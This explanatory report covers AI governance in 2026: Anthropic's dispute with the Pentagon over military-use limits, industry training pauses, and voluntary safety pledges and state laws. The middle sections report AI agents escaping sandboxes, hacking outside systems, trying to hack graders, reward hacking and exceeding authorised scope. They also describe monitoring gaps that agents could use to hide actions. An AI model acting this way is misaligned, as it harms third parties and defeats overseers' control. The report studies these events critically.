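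| Use | Public policy | Military terms, January 2026 | Anthropic's final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Designing weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden, according to Michael | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

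Michael disputes how narrow the limits were. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also rule out managing battles and developing weapons. He may have been describing the terms before the negotiations, when there were more than two restrictions. Lin lists as an undisputed fact that Anthropic held out over only two.

Both limits are narrower than a casual reader might assume. The surveillance limit covers only mass surveillance of Americans, so it doesn't protect foreigners or rule out targeted surveillance of one person. The weapons limit applies to killing "without human oversight", so it allows Claude to help choose targets if a person stays involved. It also doesn't cover autonomous cyberattacks that kill nobody. Anthropic says in its complaint that Claude cannot responsibly carry out lethal autonomous warfare "at least at present", which leaves room to drop this limit later.

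Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce either limit. Once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores how risky each prompt is, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only if somebody reported it. The limits could still have some effect, since government lawyers read contracts and officials may not want to break them, but Anthropic depended on the military to comply.

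### Should a company set limits for an army?

The Pentagon objected that Anthropic was trying to take over decisions that belong to the government. Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic wanted an "approval role". He later explained that the company's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

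A commander can reasonably dislike having to phone a supplier during a war. Michael's other main worry was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but during the litigation the government gave up the claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivery. The appeals court still found it reasonable to worry that Anthropic might train Claude in a way that made it refuse to help when lives were at stake. The judges cited a case where Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. According to Lin, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

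Anthropic had argued that Claude was too unreliable to kill people without supervision, and the judges treated such unreliability as a reason to exclude Claude. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other AI model of its kind.

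Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, makes a broader argument based on democracy. He points out that even a term as innocuous as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and he thinks elected leaders should make those decisions. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that this could be a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but replies that democracy doesn't require anyone to sell their work to the government for any purpose it likes, "on pain of destruction".

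This answer is convincing because it separates refusing a sale from controlling an army. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin agrees that the Pentagon can choose any supplier. Wiblin also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to say that AI companies should be able to restrict military use as to say that the military should decide alone. The poll is less convincing, because it doesn't give a company democratic authority. A company can also easily drop the limits it sets.

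Wiblin also answers a charge of hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who had called for more oversight of AI companies for years, replies that it matters how a government uses its power. Someone who thinks a fire chief should be able to close streets for safety can still object if the chief closes them to collect bribes. People who want safety rules for AI can therefore oppose the Pentagon's demand without contradicting themselves.

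Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the charge of naivety. Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argues that no government would let a private company control something so powerful. He concludes that Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin replies that the government's behaviour isn't necessarily acceptable just because it was predictable. He also argues that a government afraid of private power would have made rules for every AI company, instead of punishing one and signing contracts with its rivals.

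Wiblin left open whether it was naive to resist. He said legal analysts gave Anthropic a good chance of winning in court, and a win would set a precedent that helped protect the whole industry. He recorded this on 25 March, and Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures the next day. But the September ruling set the opposite precedent. Thompson was right about how hard the government would hit back, although that doesn't mean Anthropic should have given in.

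### A limit kept at a real cost

The best reason to see the limits as real restraint is that Anthropic knew about the threatened designation when it refused to remove them. It could have kept the customer by deleting two restrictions that it had no means of enforcing. The designation put far more business at risk than the agreement, which was worth at most $200 million. Even a 10% chance of losing $2 billion in other business would have been an expected loss of $200 million.

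More than 100 business customers soon contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that it feared losing at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

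These were forecasts, and Lin's order in March limited the immediate damage. Anthropic has since said that its exclusion cost it billions in lost business by its own estimate, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). But it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so the government did not cripple it. The refusal is still impressive, since Anthropic could not have known in February how things would turn out.

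The refusal may also have had commercial benefits, such as pleasing staff and customers. Still, it would have been an odd risk for a company that saw its limits only as advertising. The episode also fits Anthropic's record of keeping demanding promises but revising those that might stop it from training or releasing a model. Losing the Pentagon as a customer was expensive, but it never threatened to stop Anthropic from building its next model. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would slow down when its models became dangerous.

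### The uses that drew less attention

The military was using Claude in a war while Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about weapons that act without people. Claude supported US operations in Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted by Freedom Bunker. Al Jazeera reported that the military may have used it in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Neither limit ruled out this kind of support, as long as people made the decisions to kill.

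In a court brief supporting neither side, four human rights and technology groups argued that Anthropic's weapons limit overlooks the danger to civilians from military AI that is only partly autonomous, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). To take an invented example, an officer who spent 30 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system could approve 960 in an eight-hour shift. The officer would have been involved in every decision, but might have done little more than trust the machine. A limit on weapons "without human oversight" could still allow this if it doesn't require more than a person's involvement.

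The groups were pointing to harm that the limit was never meant to prevent, so their criticism does not fall into the perfectionism trap. The limit could also plausibly do harm, because people who hear that Anthropic refused to let Claude kill on its own may assume that Claude's other military uses are safe and stop asking about them.

It is harder to show that this happened. The dispute may have increased scrutiny of military AI overall, because it brought Anthropic's terms into court and gave the groups a reason to file their brief. Wiblin thinks AI surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had already singled out, have become more controversial in Silicon Valley since the refusal. If people have become more worried about those uses but not about AI that helps officers choose targets, the critics have a point.

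### Did the refusal change what the military could do?

The limits could prevent a use of AI only if the Pentagon wanted that use and could not get it elsewhere. In February, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the limits had no immediate effect, and Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over who decides how the military can use Claude.

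Parnell's statement doesn't rule out later changes. A future secretary might want different things, and government lawyers might decide that some new form of surveillance is legal. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted secretary might welcome such limits as a restraint on a less scrupulous successor. But a limit in one company's contract restrains a successor only if no other company will supply the same thing without that limit.

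In early 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and officials admitted that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work. One said they were still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Anthropic's refusal might therefore have delayed a forbidden use for a few months, if the Pentagon had wanted one. After that, the Pentagon could turn to companies that had accepted its terms, just as a user blocked by one company's filter can switch to a rival's model.

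The refusal would have mattered much more if other companies had joined it. Wiblin reports that OpenAI and Microsoft supported the legal challenge to the designation, but opposing a rival's punishment is much easier than refusing the same contract. The appeals ruling has also made it riskier to copy Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government may now be able to use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's stated needs. If the ruling stands, Anthropic's refusal could make other companies less willing to set their own limits. A law restricting the Pentagon's use of AI would avoid this problem because it would apply whichever company supplied the model.

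## Temporary pauses and restricted releases in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a security test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the next five months, OpenAI paused training twice, Anthropic paused some of its own training and testing, and both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These events are the best evidence so far on whether a leading AI company would ever stop work for safety reasons, which people had argued about since 2023.

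### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well models can turn security flaws into working attacks. The agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) were supposed to stay inside a sandbox. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

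In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, so the weakness was in how it tested models internally.

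The news led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, it reported three cases in which Claude had got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude didn't need to break out of anything, because someone had mistakenly left an outside organisation's test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, and one invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic suspects that the models explained away signs that the systems were real. It also found them too willing to do harm to finish a task. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test.

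### What stopped and what continued

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in settings called environments and gets rewards for doing them well.

The table relies mainly on the companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) is the source for the end of the September pause, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) is the source for the details of Anthropic's latest delay.

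| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | Testing and repair of existing environments | About a month | A stricter review that repaired environments had to pass |
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
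| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Use of released models | Resumed by 31 August | Better sandboxes, live monitoring and new rules for testers |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitoring system; some environments still needed manual review |
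| OpenAI, September | General access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Access to the rest of the model | No fixed period | OpenAI planned to admit more defenders |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape | 11 days | Repairs and tighter limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Small-scale research | At least six weeks | Anthropic will decide in January 2027 |

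Companies also held back whole models. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. His explanation for the delay suggests that Meta saw a reason to wait, but it doesn't show how much risk the delay removed.

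### How much OpenAI's pauses achieved

The first pause stopped OpenAI from training its newest models on research systems that had just proved insecure. OpenAI used the time to search those systems for weaknesses, isolate them better and extend its monitoring. Before July, it mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, and didn't cover all work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who get an alert about a serious breach should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes outlasted the pause, so they probably reduced risk more than the two-week delay did.

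But OpenAI seems to have resumed too early. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, paused more of its work and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, which they did. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the weaknesses let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

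The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The flaw was therefore presumably there during the first pause, when OpenAI looked for weaknesses and missed it.

The September incident was much less serious than July's. OpenAI says that its agents found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors seeing their activity, which is some evidence that the earlier work helped. Still, the second pause was three days shorter than the first, which had left these security gaps unfixed. OpenAI didn't announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks the public could easily have believed that the pause was still on.

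### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model can qualify by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. In one test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the computer's browser opened a file.

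OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the restriction was narrow, since businesses could use Astra in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's developer interface about a week after the launch. For these users, safety depends on the model refusing dangerous requests and on filters catching those it doesn't refuse.

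In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but if attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would still have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The overall risk should be lower because OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for signs of misuse afterwards.

Releasing Astra with restrictions was safer than releasing it without them. OpenAI could also have withheld the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos for about four months. OpenAI decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the standard in its own framework, and it did not need an outsider to agree.

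OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the July attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added security systems as bait, which the models could attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, citing how well it kept to what it was authorised to do. These results were a poor guide to the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it reportedly did not stay within its authorised scope reliably.

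Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra addressed a stated danger more directly than a two-week pause, because customers never got the model that had misbehaved. It did less to reduce danger inside the company, where the July attack had started. It also did not stop OpenAI from developing later versions, and Gray Swan has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What Anthropic's pauses achieved

Anthropic's pause in outside cyber evaluations closely matched the failure that prompted it. The company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Before testing resumed, it asked outside organisations to disable internet access by default and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. They also had to check that every task was solvable, because agents often look for another way to complete an impossible one. Keeping the pause short was sensible,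 because evaluators can't discover dangerous abilities through tests that have been stopped.

The work on training environments addressed a deeper cause. In a flawed environment, a model can earn its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where this was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better in the cyber simulations.

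Given this experiment, the April freeze looks more valuable than the summer pauses, although it attracted far less attention. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations in its spring security work, especially those run by outsiders. The incidents it reported in July came from that gap.

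Even with these pauses, Anthropic was speeding up. From about 11 weeks of internal data, up to late October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed on some points and that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

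If METR is right, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 1.8 years. The pauses may have slowed Anthropic, but they did not return it to its 2025 speed.

The delay Anthropic announced in November was more ambitious. According to Mynavi News, the company has moved dozens of technical staff from teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Tech Trenches points out that the company has meanwhile kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November.

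Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days attracted more scorn. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h but now thinks 85 is closer, and he argues that the driver needs to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the capability level he fears, in which case the rule would add 84 days in total. That is far short of stopping, but compared with no rule, it gives researchers two weeks to study each model before it helps to build the next one.

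### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Besides the Hugging Face incident, his main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. He thought this could happen too fast for people to understand and control the results.

He believes a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could "greatly reduce the risk".

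By that standard, the pauses of 2026 were very short. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, and Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. Amodei doesn't claim that one company could gain a year or two by itself, and he says that pacing does not mean halting training. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
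2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which doesn't slow anything down directly but would help others verify a slowdown.

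The idea had wide support in the industry. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July about making it possible to pace AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's essay. Musk did not expect research to slow, but thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

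Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

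### Evaluators inside the companies

Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This fits Amodei's belief that companies copy one another's good practices. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then usually take more interest in it.

By 15 October, six METR employees had started work as evaluators with office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has more limited access and needs approval to publish.

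The best evidence that such access is useful comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher there from 21 July to 11 August, before either company had made its pledge. The two researchers found serious gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI was relying on as a safeguard. Agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports the researchers' estimate that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring.

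The same exercise also showed how much external evaluations depend on the company. OpenAI got a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. METR's later terms with Anthropic are better because METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

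Mowshowitz praises the pledges but says they have not entirely "survived contact with reality". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide, so evaluators don't get the full access of an employee. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell doubts that six people can audit a frontier company, though he would rather have them than nobody. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

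Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Such a large contract gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic satisfied, even though paying it to evaluate models would not by itself break these rules. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, though critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Anthropic says the funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

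### Could voluntary oversight hold back the law?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He therefore questions whether the industry should police itself, especially guided by a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The fear is that if evaluators chosen by the companies reassure politicians, legislators may not create inspectors with legal powers. The voluntary White House agreement of September 2026 encourages similar evaluations, so politicians could plausibly treat them as enough.

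Supporters reply that voluntary steps are meant to cover the time before a law passes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route" because laws take time. In June, before the industry had its own scheme, he had already called for giving government the power to intervene against dangerous AI systems in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

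His November essay was more specific. He wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and to require embedded evaluators. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they follow the new rules. A company hoping that evaluators would make law unnecessary would have little reason to ask for these laws.

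Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent. A leaked draft bill that it shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. He also mentions a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and its August report names two alignment failures. Legislators who relied on the letter would have been more reassured than Anthropic's own investigation justified.

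Nobody has yet shown that evaluators delayed or weakened a law. They could instead make one easier to write by finding out what inspectors need to see and which redactions are reasonable. Whether this happens depends partly on what they publish. A METR report that a company is ignoring serious flaws would strengthen the case for legal powers, because METR can't order anyone to stop.

### Would a leading company stop on its own?

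OpenAI voluntarily stopped training some of its most important models in the summer and paused again, more broadly, in September. Many people had doubted that a leading AI company would pause by itself, and taken literally, that doubt was wrong. Karnofsky had argued that rivals would take advantage of such a pause.

It is still reasonable to doubt that a company would pause long enough to fall behind its competitors. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it had legal and commercial reasons to secure its systems, whatever it believed about catastrophe. Both of its training pauses ended within weeks, after it had made a set of repairs. It demanded more evidence that its models were aligned before restarting its largest training run, but it was satisfied by 28 August.

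We can also learn little from these pauses about what happens to a company that stops alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training during the summer, so neither stopped alone then. OpenAI's September pause was too short to affect the race much. Anthropic's current delay is a better test because OpenAI has been training since October. The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement is hard to interpret because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

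Anthropic may have made the largest competitive sacrifice of the year when it held back Mythos. Amodei says the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. But a company that delays a release can still use the model to build the next one, an advantage it would also give up if it delayed training.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now say they would stop work under certain conditions. In September, OpenAI promised to respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and it cited its summer pause as proof. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. These statements leave each company to decide when its condition is met, as did the promise Anthropic withdrew in February. Unlike that promise, they name no capability thresholds that outsiders could check. Mowshowitz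 says Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would notice if he were wrong.

If Anthropic finishes its security work and starts training in January as planned, it will have shown that it can tolerate a six-week delay. If the work were unfinished in January and Anthropic waited several more months while OpenAI trained a better model, that would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

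## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026 and the laws passed between them

The United States has tried voluntary AI safety pledges twice, under President Biden in July 2023 and under President Trump in September 2026. In between, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union adopted binding rules, while Congress passed no general law on the safety of frontier models.

If weak measures lead to stronger ones, we would expect later rules to include what companies had already promised and add to it. If they displace stronger ones, we would expect politicians to use the pledges as a reason not to legislate. There is some evidence of both.

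### The eight pledges of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the 2023 pledges. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The government had pushed for the pledges. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met most of the companies' leaders two months before the first companies signed, to stress their responsibility for making safe products.

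The companies made eight commitments:

1. Test models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with governments and with one another.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop ways to mark or trace sound and images made by AI.
6. Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
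8. Use AI on major social problems, and help people learn about it.

The July version covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose models were always slightly weaker than the best on the market would have promised nothing about them. In September, the White House changed the pledge to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

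### What the companies could show for their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

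The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, well above the average for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. If so, part of the difference is due to which companies chose to sign early rather than to the effect of signing.

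Companies did best at marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no audio or image models and got the points anyway. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the average in any other area. Without this area, the overall average would fall to about 47%.

The companies did worst at protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this area as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. Still, at least one company had disclosed something for each of the three indicators in this area, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

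Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the low score on rewarding people who report flaws (34%), because such a programme works only if outsiders know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

Yes-or-no scoring can be too generous as well as too harsh. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. More importantly, the researchers had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that had refused to sign, so they could show that companies could document about half of what they had promised, but not how much of that half the companies would have done anyway. The White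 House had also set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises.

### An executive order and a vetoed bill

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, says that his colleagues never thought pledges would be enough, and that this was why Biden followed up with an executive order in October 2023 (Sanger, 2026). The order required developers who used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model to tell the government about it and hand over the results of their safety tests, whereas the pledges had let companies decide what to share. The order also created the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit in the Commerce Department that would write standards and test models before their release.

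Buchanan has an interest in presenting his pledges as a first step, and he has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies. But the order supports his account, because it came only three months after the pledges and made part of them compulsory. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though nobody revoked the weaker, voluntary pledges. His administration also renamed the institute, which Sanger calls "a bit player" in current debates.

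In August 2024, California's legislators approved SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that, as a state law, a new president could not simply have cancelled. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, as several companies already did, and be able to shut their models down completely. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers for violations.

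OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, including less enforcement before any harm occurred. After legislators made some of the changes, it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Siméon Campos had predicted in 2023 that companies would lobby for a weak law, which fits Anthropic's request for a weaker bill better than the other three companies' opposition to the whole bill.

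Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". Critics usually make this objection to voluntary measures, but SB 1047 was stricter than anything companies had promised. Newsom's objection would have been convincing if a broader law had been within reach. On 29 September 2025, he signed a weaker law that also focuses on the largest models.

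The veto is poor evidence that the pledges displaced the bill, because Newsom did not rely on them. The pledges also did not stop the legislature from passing the bill in California, where most of these companies are based.

### What the later laws took from the companies

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use, how they protect model weights and who makes the decisions. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been publishing such frameworks for more than a year.

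SB 53 also went beyond the frameworks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it lets each company decide how much risk to accept, and before the final vote legislators removed a requirement for audits. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

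New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the act closer to California's law. The final act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours and will be overseen by a new office in the state's financial regulator.

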